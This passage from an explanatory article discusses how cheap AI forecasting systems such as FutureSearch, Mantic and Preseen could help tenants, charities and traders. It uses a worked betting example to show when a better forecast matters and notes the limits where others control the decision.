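Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, whereas FutureSearch answered his question about colds for $8. He estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. A tenant could therefore ask how likely she is to win a case against her landlord, and a small charity could compare two projects, without a bank's or ministry's budget. A patients' group could check a hospital's forecast, or ask about a treatment that the hospital had not considered. Questions about the effects of a decision remain harder for these systems, and people who consult the same few models may all make the same mistakes.

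Richer customers may still get better forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic forecasts regulatory changes for a large American company in the industry affected. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen thinks ordinary traders without expensive AI may soon be unable to profit on prediction markets, and he worries that Russia or China might have better systems. Preseen benefits if customers fear falling behind. Veselovsky's co-founder, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. His success shows that someone can start with little money, but such stories leave out the people who tried and lost.

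The value of a better forecast depends on whether people are competing. Suppose the tenant's chance of winning her case is 60%, but a cheap system puts it at 50%. Someone relying on that system might sell, for 55 cents, a bet that pays $1 if she wins. The bet is worth 60 cents, so the seller loses 5 cents on average to a buyer with the better forecast. But the tenant herself may lose nothing by using the cheap system. If she would bring the case at any chance above 30%, she will bring it with either forecast.

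Easily available forecasts help people less with decisions that someone else controls. A borrower can use a forecast to judge how much debt she can safely take on, but the lender still chooses which score to use and the cut-off for approving her loan.
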